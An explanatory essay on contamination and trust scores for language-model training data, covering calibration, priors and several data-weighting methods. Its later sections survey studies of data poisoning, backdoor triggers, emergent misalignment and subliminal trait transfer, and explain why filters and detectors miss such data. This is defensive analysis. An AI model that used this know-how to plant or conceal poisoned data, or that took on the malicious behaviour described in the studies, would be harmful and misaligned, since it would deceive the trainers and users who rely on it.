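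The reviewers' error rates are rarely known in advance. Hanada and Futami show that three reviewers who judge the same examples are enough to estimate them without any true labels. Two are enough if high-scoring and low-scoring examples have different contamination rates. Both results require each reviewer to do better than chance, to make mistakes independently of the others, and to have the same error rates at every score. The last condition is hard to meet for training data, because reviewers are likely to err most on borderline examples, which tend to have middling scores. It would also fail if reviewers could see the scores while judging.

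In a simulation with three reviewers, 8,000 examples and a perfectly calibrated predictor, the estimated ECE averaged 0.013, although the true value was zero. A small positive estimate therefore does not prove miscalibration.

Ignoring reviewers' errors can make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami tested this on four real tabular datasets with simulated reviewers, using three standard methods to adjust existing predictors towards the average of the noisy labels. Calibration against the true labels got worse in 11 of the 12 cases. On income data, for example, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.066 to 0.123, while the same method with corrected labels lowered it to 0.024. Even with corrected labels, one of the three methods worsened calibration on a medical spending dataset.

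A harder test used photographs of animals and vehicles labelled by real people, so the assumptions might not hold. Adjusting the predictor to the raw labels made it look better calibrated against those labels but worse against the benchmark's reference labels. The corrected adjustment made it look worse against the raw labels but better against the reference labels. The corrected ECE moved in the same direction as the ECE measured against the reference labels.

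Liu and colleagues' method in *LWCAL* needs only one noisy label per example and no estimate of the error rates. It uses isotonic regression, with less weight on calibration labels to which the classifier assigns low probability. In experiments on small tables, it cut the ECE from 0.158 to 0.053 when 10% of labels were wrong, but the ECE rose from 0.185 to 0.198 when 40% were wrong. The method is circular because it uses the classifier's confidence to weight the labels meant to correct that confidence. If the classifier is confidently wrong about some group of examples, the labels that would expose the problem get less weight.

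### What the language-model papers measured

The three main methods for scoring language-model data make different claims about their numbers, and their experiments test different things.

| Method | What the score is meant to be | Evidence about the scores | Evidence about the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Probability that a label is correct | Average annotator reliability; a few low-scoring labels | Win rates |
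| PLC-DPO | Weight for a training action | AUROC; average weights | Win rates |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Posterior weight reflecting safety | Histograms of weights | Harmful score; task accuracy |

None of this evidence is a reliability diagram, an ECE or a Brier score for individual examples.

RE-PO comes closest to needing calibrated scores, since its score is explicitly a posterior probability. Its convergence theorem assumes that the language model is calibrated and does not prove it. Cao and colleagues argue that their experiment with added noise eases this concern, but it checked only the estimated reliabilities, which are averages of the scores. A correct average does not establish calibration, since all three sets of scores in the second table had one, including the overconfident set and the set that treated every example alike.

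Cho and colleagues call PLC-DPO's standardised margin "calibrated", but standardising it does not involve observed frequencies. They also warn against treating the resulting weights as an audit of the dataset, and their results support this warning. When they deliberately flipped 5% of the labels on hard pairs, "flipped" was the leading state for 26% of all pairs. Read as probabilities, the weights would imply that only about 7% of the deliberately flipped labels were wrong.

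The scheduler's weights can't be calibrated probabilities without a further step, because the softmax fixes their average whatever the file contains. In a file of 1,000 examples, the average is 0.001, or 1 on the rescaled axis in one of Hu and colleagues' plots. Calibrated probabilities of being harmless would average 0.9 in a file with 10% harmful examples and 0.1 in a file with 90%. A provider could check a few hundred examples and fit a curve from weights to the observed share of harmless examples, but the curve would hold only for that file.

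The closest to a wider test on text is the benchmark Chibane and colleagues used, which includes news articles, reviews and text messages. Its classifiers are linear models, and those for text use word frequencies, so the results may not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters. The results also concern category labels, not preferences or safety.

The missing measurements would have taken little work, because all three groups planted contamination in their own data and knew which labels they had flipped or which examples were harmful. RE-PO's scores could go straight into a reliability diagram, although the unaltered labels contain natural errors, so some correctly flagged labels would look like false positives. A favourable result would still apply only to the kind of contamination that the researchers planted. A method calibrated on random flips could be badly miscalibrated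 when errors concentrate on long answers or close comparisons.

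## How far the scores depend on the prior

Researchers use the word "prior" for several choices, which affect a trust score in different ways:

- The contamination rate is the share of bad examples that the analyst expects. It sets the odds before the model looks at any particular example.
- The spread of the contaminating distribution determines how much probability the model gives to a bad observation at any one value.
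- A prior on data weights, as in the Bayesian Data Scheduler, limits how unequal the weights can become.
- The starting value of an iterative algorithm is not a prior at all. It does not appear in the posterior, and it has no effect if the algorithm runs until it reaches the only solution.

### The contamination rate

In the worked example, good observations come from $N(0,1)$ and contaminated ones from $N(0,10^2)$. For an observation at 3, assumed contamination rates of 1%, 5% and 20% give contamination probabilities of 0.08, 0.31 and 0.68. For an observation at 5, all three rates give a probability above 0.99.

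Raising the prior probability of contamination from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds of contamination by about 25 in both cases. At 3, the odds rise from 0.09 to 2.2, so contamination becomes the more likely explanation. At 5, they rise from about 240 to about 5,900, so contamination is almost certain under either prior.

The distance at which $r$ passes 0.5 is 3.73 with an assumed rate of 1% and 2.73 with an assumed rate of 20%. If the true rate is 5%, only about ten observations in 1,000 fall between those distances. Changing the assumed rate moves few observations across 0.5 because the two distributions are so different.

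Preference labels usually provide much weaker evidence than the observation at 5. To match it, a label would need a probability of about 0.00004 under the language model. The odd-looking label in the first section had a probability of 0.2, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.73 as the assumed flip rate rose from 1% to 40%.

### When the data override the assumed rate

An analyst who is unsure of the rate can give it a prior of its own, usually a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. If an expert checks $n$ examples and finds $k$ contaminated, the expected rate becomes

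$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The prior therefore counts for as much as $a+b$ checked examples. Beta(1, 19) and beta(5, 95) both have a mean of 5%. After an expert checks 1,000 examples and finds ten contaminated, the two priors give expected rates of 1.1% and 1.4%, so the data have mostly overridden both. An unchecked file of the same size provides less information because its indicators stay hidden.

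The prior matters more when contamination is very rare. If one example in 10,000 is contaminated, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, which is enough to rule out high rates but not to distinguish between very low ones. Under a beta($a$, $b$) prior, the expected rate is then about $a/1000$. It is 0.098% under beta(1, 19) and 0.018% under beta(0.1842, 3.5), which Verdinelli and Wasserman used, although both priors have a mean of 5%. A new observation at 4 then has a contamination probability of 0.21 under the first prior and 0.05 under the second.

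Verdinelli and Wasserman chose their prior so that the rate of bad observations would be below one half with 99% probability. The prior also puts much of its probability close to zero, so before any data are seen, it gives 15 observations a 72% chance of all being good, compared with 46% if the rate is fixed at 5%. For Darwin's 15 plant measurements, they reported similar posterior probabilities that all were good, 67.0% under their prior and 43.5% with the fixed rate. Two priors with the same mean can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about a small dataset.

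More data will not help if the rate is not identifiable. When the contaminating distribution is unknown, the data set only a lower bound on the rate, and the prior determines how far above that bound the estimate falls. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out a similar problem in their model of switched survey answers. In that survey, 20.2% of the recorded answers were "yes". Many combinations of a switching rate and a true share of "yes" answers produce exactly this figure:

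| Assumed switching rate | True share of "yes" answers | Probability that a recorded "yes" was switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.6% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 16.9% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 12.7% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.99 |

Surveying a million students would not show which row is right. The published probability of 0.35 is an average over possibilities like these rows, weighted by priors that other researchers had based on an earlier study of self-reported behaviour. Flipped preference labels have the same problem if the dataset has no clear-cut pairs.

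### Why a vague contaminating distribution lowers the scores

Making the contaminating distribution very wide makes the model much less likely to classify anything as contaminated. An analyst who knows little about the bad data may want to do this because it seems cautious. The table shows contamination probabilities at a contamination rate of 5%.

| Standard deviation of the contaminating distribution | Observation at 3 | Observation at 4 | Observation at 5 |
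|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.61 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

The area under a density is 1, so a distribution ten times as wide is about a tenth as high near its centre. Raising the contaminating distribution's standard deviation from 10 to 100 lowers its density at 3 from 0.038 to 0.0040. The good density there stays at 0.0044, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8.6 to 0.9. An observation three standard deviations from the centre of the good distribution now counts as slight evidence that it is good, because the wide distribution spreads its probability out to values in the hundreds.

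This is the Bartlett-Lindley effect, named after two statisticians who discussed it in 1957. It arises whenever one explanation has a free parameter that the other lacks. Spreading the prior for that parameter over more values favours the simpler explanation.

An improper prior is the limiting case. Its density is the same constant $k$ over the whole number line, so its total area is infinite. The value of $k$ is arbitrary, but the contamination probability depends on it. If the analyst instead approaches a flat density by widening a normal distribution, the contamination probability of any given observation falls to zero, however extreme it is. An improper prior on the common centre of the two distributions does not cause this problem, because its constant multiplies the terms for both explanations and cancels out.

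Verdinelli and Wasserman gave the shift of a contaminated observation a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000, to imitate a flat prior. The plant measurements run only from $-67$ to 75, so the effect should be strong. Yet they report a contamination probability of almost 0.40 for the lowest value, and a direct calculation does not agree. For each way of dividing the observations, it averages the likelihood over the unknown mean and variance and multiplies by the prior probability of that division. The results, relative to the case with no contamination, are:

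| Contaminated observations | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Only $-67$ | 0.071 |
| Only $-48$ | 0.015 |
| Both $-67$ and $-48$ | 0.010 |
| Only one of the other 13 | 0.037 in total |

The remaining divisions add less than 0.005. The contamination probability of $-67$ is therefore about 0.07, and the probability that all 15 observations are good is about 0.88. With a standard deviation of 100 for the shift, the same method gives $-67$ a contamination probability of roughly 0.4.

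The sampler may have run for too few steps, as each run had 15 from an arbitrary starting point. If a run starts with both low values marked as contaminated, the other 13 values lie close together and make the low values look extreme, so the sampler may need dozens of steps to leave that arrangement. The starting point would then have affected the published scores, even though it is not part of the model.

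### Priors on the scheduler's weights

Hu and colleagues tested several priors on the raw scores that their scheduler converts into data weights. Each training file had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

| Prior on each raw score | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.2 | 93.7% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 20.4 | 93.2% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 21.2 | 93.1% |
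| Normal, mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.1 | 20.2 | 93.1% |
| Normal, mean 0.1, standard deviation 1 | 21.8 | 93.1% |
| Normal, mean 0.1, standard deviation 10 | 20.1 | 93.4% |

Every normal prior made harmful answers about 17 times as common. Hu and colleagues suggest that a flat prior leaves the weights freer to change. They argue that a normal prior may impose a wrong constraint because a provider doesn't know how much of a customer's file is harmful.

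The results do not fit this explanation well. A normal prior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ adds the term

$$\frac{\mu - v_i}{\sigma^2}$$

to the gradient for raw score $v_i$. For a score one unit above the mean, this term is $-100$ when $\sigma = 0.1$ and $-0.01$ when $\sigma = 10$. If the constraint caused the harm, making it 10,000 times weaker should have brought the result close to that of the flat prior. Instead, the harmful score moved from 20.2 to 20.1.

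A normal prior on the raw scores mainly limits how unequal the weights can be. It doesn't express a belief about how much of the file is harmful, either. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an example whose score is one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight about 10% larger than an example at the mean. With $\sigma = 10$, its weight is about 22,000 times as large, so this prior lets the weights differ easily enough to separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

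Changing the mean from 0 to 0.1 should also make no difference, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax. Two pairs of priors in the table differ only in their mean, and the harmful scores within each pair differ by 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. These gaps roughly indicate how much the scores vary between runs, and the scores for the five normal priors span only 1.7 points.

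The optimiser could explain why the strength of the prior hardly mattered. Hu and colleagues train the language model with a version of Adam, which rescales gradients so that small and large ones produce steps of similar size. If they also updated the raw scores this way, even a very weak prior could strongly shift an example's score during the many steps when that example was not in the current batch. But this would at most make the weights equal, and the scheduler without weights had a harmful score of only 11.2 on a file with three times as much harmful data, so something else must have contributed to harmful scores above 20.

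### Whether a flat prior gives a proper posterior

The flat prior performed best, but it leaves the individual scores without a proper posterior. Fixing one score at zero would stop all the scores from growing together, but the posterior would still be improper. For a given language model, the weighted average of the losses always lies between the smallest and largest loss in the file, so the likelihood of the scores never falls below some positive number. Its integral over the unlimited range of scores is therefore infinite.

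A flat prior on raw scores is also far from neutral about the weights. With two examples, it gives the first example's weight $w$ a density proportional to

$$\frac{1}{w(1-w)}.$$

This prior puts nearly three times as much mass on weights between 0.001 and 0.01 as on weights between 0.4 and 0.6, although the second range is 22 times as wide. With more examples, it favours giving almost all the weight to a few of them. That may help the scheduler separate examples sharply, but it is a strong assumption. A flat prior on the weights themselves would be proper, because weights that add up to 1 are bounded.

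Among the versions that store individual scores, therefore, only those with normal priors can have a proper posterior, and they performed far worse. The scheduler's good results seem to depend on where a finite run of updates stops rather than on the posterior those updates are meant to sample.

### The scheduler's starting weights

Hu and colleagues also tried starting all the raw scores at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The harmful scores were 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1 respectively, and task accuracy stayed between 93.58% and 93.69%. They conclude that the method is insensitive to its starting weights.

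These starting scores are all equivalent because the softmax gives each of the 1,000 examples a weight of 0.001 when every score is equal, whether the scores are 0.001 or 10. The experiment therefore measured variation between runs. Harmful scores of 1.1 and 1.5 mean 11 and 15 harmful answers out of 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A real test would start different examples at different values. For instance, starting the harmful examples two units above the rest would give each of them about 7.4 times the weight of a harmless one. If the scheduler still lowered their weights, its result would not depend on favourable starting values.

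### RE-PO's starting reliability

RE-PO has no prior on annotator reliability, although Cao and colleagues call its initial value a "prior belief". Each update moves the reliability estimate towards the average probability that the annotator's labels are correct, and the initial value does not enter that average directly. A real prior would be included in every update. If it counted as ten earlier labels, nine of them correct, the estimate for an annotator whose 20 actual labels averaged 0.6 would move towards $(9 + 12)/30 = 0.7$ instead of 0.6.

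The starting value nevertheless affected the results. Cao and colleagues varied it for Mistral-7B with the DPO loss and measured win rates in percent:

| Initial reliability | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.90 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |

All four starting values beat plain DPO, which had an adjusted win rate of 28.5, but the gain was 7.0 points at 0.90 and between 2.4 and 2.9 points at the others. Cao and colleagues explain that a high starting value puts too much trust in wrong labels early on, while a low one slows learning. If so, we would expect a gradual decline on either side of the best value, but the adjusted win rates were similar at every value except 0.90. On the unadjusted measure, 0.75 did slightly better than 0.90. Some of the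 advantage of 0.90 could be chance, especially since the main experiments used the setting that scored best on the same benchmark.

RE-PO's convergence theorem implies that the initial reliability estimates don't affect the result, but it assumes that the language model stays fixed. In training, the model changes along with the reliability estimates. The initial estimates affect which labels the model learns from, and the model's predictions then affect later estimates.

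Even with a fixed model, convergence can be slow. At the start of DPO training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every pair has $p = 0.5$ and the update does not change the reliability estimate. Suppose the model later gives each recorded label a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the annotator's true reliability is 0.9. A full update moves an estimate of 0.75 to 0.7545 and one of 0.99 to 0.9899, but RE-PO moves the estimate only a tenth of that distance after each batch. Halving the error would take roughly 270 batches from 0.75 and 1,500 from 0.99, so an initial estimate that is too high can persist for most of a training run.

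The results on MultiPref, the dataset with 227 identified annotators, fit this account. Cao and colleagues tried starting reliabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Higher starting values moved the main group of final estimates closer to 1 and narrowed its spread. A group of annotators with much lower estimates remained at every starting value, for both language models. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that RE-PO does not merely reproduce its starting value. That is fair for the low group, but the main group's final estimates still depended on the starting value.

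The score of a single label depends heavily on the annotator's reliability. If the language model gives a label a probability of 0.3, the label's contamination probability is 0.37 for an annotator with a reliability of 0.80 but only 0.02 for one with a reliability of 0.99. RE-PO's list of suspect annotators is therefore more dependable than the exact scores it gives to other annotators' labels.

### PLC-DPO's fixed constants

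PLC-DPO adds a constant to the score of each of its three states, clean, flipped and tied. Cho and colleagues describe these constants as weak anchors for the early estimates, which the evidence should dominate once the margins become informative. But the constants do not fade during training. The log odds of clean against flipped are always

$$a_c - a_f + \frac{2z}{\tau_1},$$

where $z$ is the standardised margin. With the main setting of $\tau_1 = 0.55$, making clean nine times as likely as flipped beforehand has the same effect as raising every margin by 0.6 standard deviations. If the margins follow a normal distribution, equal constants make flipped more likely than clean for half of all pairs, while the nine-to-one prior reduces that share to about 27%.

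The published sensitivity tests do not vary these constants. Cho and colleagues compared three recipes, called conservative, balanced and aggressive, which differ in correction strength, warm-up and response to the margin all at once. They also retrained Qwen2.5-7B 24 times, changing one of six other settings each time. All 24 models beat plain DPO, with average win rates from 52.9% to 64.4% and a mean of 59.3%. The default settings scored 58.3%.

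Much of that spread could come from random variation between runs. Across three random seeds, PLC-DPO's win rates had standard deviations of 1.5, 1.6 and 7.0 points on the three benchmarks used in these tests. If the benchmarks vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 24 repeats with identical settings would typically differ by nine or ten points. The tests are good evidence that PLC-DPO does not need one lucky setting to beat DPO on this dataset, but they provide little evidence about which settings matter and none about the prior.

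### Ranges of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces a single prior with a set of reasonable ones and reports the lowest and highest results. In the worked example, suppose the analyst considers any contamination rate from 1% to 20% and any standard deviation from 10 to 100 for the contaminating distribution:

| Observation | Lowest contamination probability | Highest contamination probability |
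|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.9998 |

Under every prior in the set, the observations at 0 and 2 are probably good and the one at 5 is probably contaminated. The observations at 3 and 4 could be either. A trainer could act on the clear cases and send the others to a reviewer.

Sometimes the analyst can find an upper limit on a score without choosing a range of widths. If the contaminating distribution is normal and has the same centre as the good one, an outlying observation's score is highest when the contaminating distribution's standard deviation equals the observation's distance from the centre. At a contamination rate of 5%, the observation at 3 can score at most 0.49, so no width makes contamination the more likely explanation. A contaminating distribution with a different shape, such as a tight cluster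 around 3, could do so.

Trying every combination takes too long when each one requires a new run of the sampler. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster check. It raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and measures how much the posterior changes. The method does this by reweighting the existing draws, without running the sampler again. Doing the same to the likelihood helps explain why the posterior is sensitive to the prior. If the posterior responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information about that quantity. If it responds to both, the prior and the data may disagree.

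A beta(2, 38) prior on the contamination rate, combined with 1,000 examples that an expert has reviewed, illustrates what such a check can detect. Powers of 0.5 and 2 make the effect easy to see.

| Contaminated examples found | Expected rate, power 0.5 | Expected rate, original prior | Expected rate, power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13% | 1.15% | 1.21% |
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.19% | 0.28% |

With ten contaminated examples, the prior hardly matters. With none, the estimate nearly doubles between the weakest and strongest versions.

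Power-scaling can test only what the analyst has written as a prior. If the model fixes the contaminating distribution's width at 10, power-scaling will not show whether the scores depend on that number. The analyst has to give the width a proper prior first. Power-scaling also cannot assess the scheduler's flat prior, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. It does not apply to starting values either.

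An interval around each score would show users these uncertainties. It can be taken from the spread of an observation's contamination probability across a sampler's draws, which shows how much the score depends on parameters that the data leave uncertain. In the earlier example with a centre at either $-1$ or $+1$, the observation at 3 had an average score of 0.49, and its interval would run from 0.04 to 0.94. This interval holds for one prior, so the analyst should also report the range across priors. RE-PO and the scheduler produce only one set of scores per run, so a trainer would have to repeat the training with different seeds and starting values to see which examples keep a low score.

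## What a high or low score does and does not show

Before acting on a preference label's contamination probability of, say, 0.64, a trainer needs to know what the number measures, what scale it is on and what evidence produced it. Different methods measure different things. RE-PO's score concerns flipped labels, the Bayesian Data Scheduler's weights compare examples within one file, and an influence score estimates how training on an example would change the model's behaviour. A correctly labelled pair of harmful answers could therefore get a good score from RE-PO and still do damage in training.

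### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} \;=\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \;+\; \log\frac{p(x \mid \text{contaminating})}{p(x \mid \text{good})}.$$

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good gives the last term that name. Alan Turing used the same quantity in wartime codebreaking and measured it in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm. Doubling the odds adds 3 decibans, and multiplying them by ten adds 10. Good describes one deciban, a factor of about 5/4 in the odds, as roughly the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive.

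The label with a score of 0.64 could have the following breakdown:

| Item | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, if one label in ten is flipped | 1/9 | −9.5 |
| The language model gives the rejected answer an 80% chance of being better | 4 | +6.0 |
| A second annotator, who is right 80% of the time, prefers the rejected answer | 4 | +6.0 |
| Final odds | 16/9 | +2.5 |

A colleague who thinks only one label in a hundred is flipped can keep the same 12 decibans of evidence, change the prior to −20, and get a probability of 0.14 that this label is flipped. The two trainers can then see that they disagree only about the flip rate.

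The two pieces of evidence can be added only if they are independent, both when the label is good and when it is flipped. If the language model and the second annotator both favour longer answers, the table counts some of the evidence twice. If the annotator copied the model's verdict, the evidence is worth 6 decibans in total and the probability falls to 0.31.

The weight of evidence also depends on the assumed contaminating distribution, as in the Bartlett-Lindley effect, so a trainer who reports the weight should include the two distributions used to compute it.

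In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used weights of evidence to explain classifiers' predictions and tested the explanations with machine learning practitioners. The practitioners could use the explanations, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. That is a reason to show the prior on its own line and explain it, since a reader who overlooks it will mistake 12 decibans of evidence for near certainty.

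### From a score to a decision

Good notes that the right action usually depends on utilities as well as on evidence. Let $K$ be the cost of keeping a contaminated example and $L$ the cost of losing a good one. Keeping an example has an expected cost of $rK$ and deleting it has an expected cost of $(1-r)L$, so deletion is better when

$$r > \frac{L}{K+L}.$$

If keeping a flipped label does about as much damage as losing a good one, the threshold is 0.5 and the trainer should delete the label in the example. For an answer that could help someone commit a crime, the trainer might set $K$ at 20 times $L$, which lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 0.05. The trainer should then delete even some examples that are probably fine.

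A third option is to pay an expert to check the example. Suppose $L = 1$, $K = 20$, and an expert who never makes mistakes costs 0.5 per example. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to keep examples scored below 0.025, delete those above 0.5, and send the rest to the expert. All these thresholds are valid only if the scores are calibrated.

The rule also assumes that the harm from deleting or keeping one example doesn't depend on what happens to the others, which is often untrue. Deleting one of 500 nearly identical good examples does almost no harm, but deleting all of them may remove a skill from the model. The harm from planted documents can also depend on how many remain.

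### Unlikely examples that are good

Many trust scores are low simply because a model found the example unlikely, which can happen for very different reasons:

| Kind of example | Why the model finds it unlikely | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The data contain few examples like it | A reader who knows the language or subject |
| Difficult | The model is not capable enough | A stronger model that predicts it well |
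| Disputed | Careful people disagree about it | Several independent labels |
| Mislabelled | The recorded answer is wrong | A check against a reliable answer |
| Harmful | An aligned model avoids such answers | A judgement against a written safety policy |

Likelihood alone cannot distinguish between mislabelled, disputed and rare examples. A mislabelled example needs correcting, a disputed one may need both answers kept, and a rare one may be more useful than its neighbours.

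Rare examples can get contamination scores that are too high when the trusted reference set has too few like them. Suppose a file of 10,000 examples includes 198 good questions in Welsh and 10 contaminated ones. The probability that a Welsh example is contaminated is then 10/208, or about 0.05. But if the reference set contains so little Welsh that the trainer expects only 10 good Welsh questions in the file, the score rises to 0.5. A trainer who deletes everything above 0.3 will then delete all 198 good questions along with the 10 contaminated ones.

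The resulting model may answer Welsh speakers badly, and an English benchmark will not show this. Similarly, in earlier examples, a reweighted model gave low weights to film enthusiasts, uncalibrated detectors gave low trust to examples from small classes, and RE-PO can rate annotators with minority tastes as careless.

A filter with a fixed quota can also remove good data, because it has to fill the quota. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the safety of every example in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, and deleted the worst-scoring 20%. This removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections. It is unlikely that so much of the mathematics was unsafe. More likely, filling the quota meant deleting many examples that the model could barely tell apart.

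### Ordinary data that weakens safety

The opposite error is giving harmful data a high trust score. An outlier model can avoid this error if contaminated examples differ from good ones in something the model measures, examples are independent of one another, and contamination is common enough for the evidence to overcome the prior. Experiments since 2023 have produced harmful training sets that violate each of these assumptions.

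Early studies contradicted the assumption of separate distributions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat both became less safe after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction sets. To find the examples responsible, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, removed openly harmful entries and ranked the rest by how similar the model's internal signals were to those for known harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 13% of 520 harmful requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and to 71% after training on the 100 top-ranked ones. Training on 100 openly harmful examples produced a slightly lower rate, 66%.

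The selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. They contain nothing a content filter would flag, and removing all such examples would discard a lot of useful data. Unusual examples may carry a similar risk. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that outliers within harmless datasets can badly weaken a model's safety, so a rare example can be correct and useful and still do damage.

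### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models' answers were misaligned in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. A detector that scores only the training answers, without the prompts, would give both datasets the same scores, even though the first causes much more misalignment.

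Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained similar results by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The damage from one bad example also depends on how many others accompany it. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%.

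A doctor could spot much of the bad health advice in these examples, and a security tool could find many of the coding flaws. A filter for dangerous content can miss both because it checks for something else. The test used to judge a defence can also miss problems it doesn't measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a low harmful score on such requests, like the scheduler's, does not rule out emergent misalignment.

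It is still uncertain how widespread the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. The same file can therefore harm one model but not another, or do harm only after longer training, which a permanent "contaminated" label on each example would not show.

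### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that is even harder to detect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and trained a student model on them, after which the student named that animal as its favourite more often. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups this effect with other covert influences, in which a human reader or a language-model judge can find little or no trace of the trait in the training data.

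van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits. In one case, a Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a biased teacher, compared with 0.06% after training on numbers from an unbiased one. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the sequences of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

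A whole file might provide useful evidence even though a single sequence provides almost none. If the classifier's scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.53 corresponds to an average of about 0.025 decibans per sequence. A thousand sequences from one teacher would then provide about 25 decibans, which would multiply the odds by roughly 300. This calculation assumes that the small departure from 0.5 was real and that the trainer has a sample of ordinary sequences for comparison.

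A standard mixture model cannot add up the evidence in this way because it draws each indicator independently. That assumption is wrong when one teacher writes the whole file, because the indicators are then all 1 or all 0. The model leaves out this fact, which is the most useful one about the data.

Examining the content more closely may not help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the trait passed more easily between the teacher and the student when the same random noise was added to both models' weights. This suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections in the model they share, not on what the numbers mean.

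Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect depended on the size of the addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

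Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that two Llama models showed little effect under the usual training recipe, but both picked up the trait when the researchers trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors. A harmless result with one training method therefore does not show that the data are free of the trait.

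### A few hundred documents among millions

The remaining assumption is that contamination is not too rare. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports on 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments, the attack's success also depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data.

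If clean documents are about as long as the planted ones, the largest dataset has around 155 million documents and the prior odds of contamination are about −58 decibans. A document with 40 decibans of evidence against it, a likelihood ratio of 10,000, would still have only a 1.6% probability of being contaminated. Estimating the contamination rate from the data would not help, because even a slight error in the assumed distribution of good documents would account for far more documents than the 250 planted ones.

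A low rate of planted documents is a bigger problem for reviewing than for filtering. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the planted documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It would flag about 155,000 clean documents and 248 planted ones, too many for people to review. But deleting everything it flagged would remove only 0.1% of the data and leave two or three planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. Because losing a clean document does so little harm, the trainer can justify deleting a document without a high probability that it is contaminated.

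Whether such a detector exists depends on the attack. The planted documents in this experiment contained long runs of random tokens, so a likelihood score would probably have flagged many of them. The experiment shows how few documents an attacker needs, but it doesn't show that those documents are hard to recognise. Planted text that reads like ordinary text would violate two assumptions.

### Scores from inside the model

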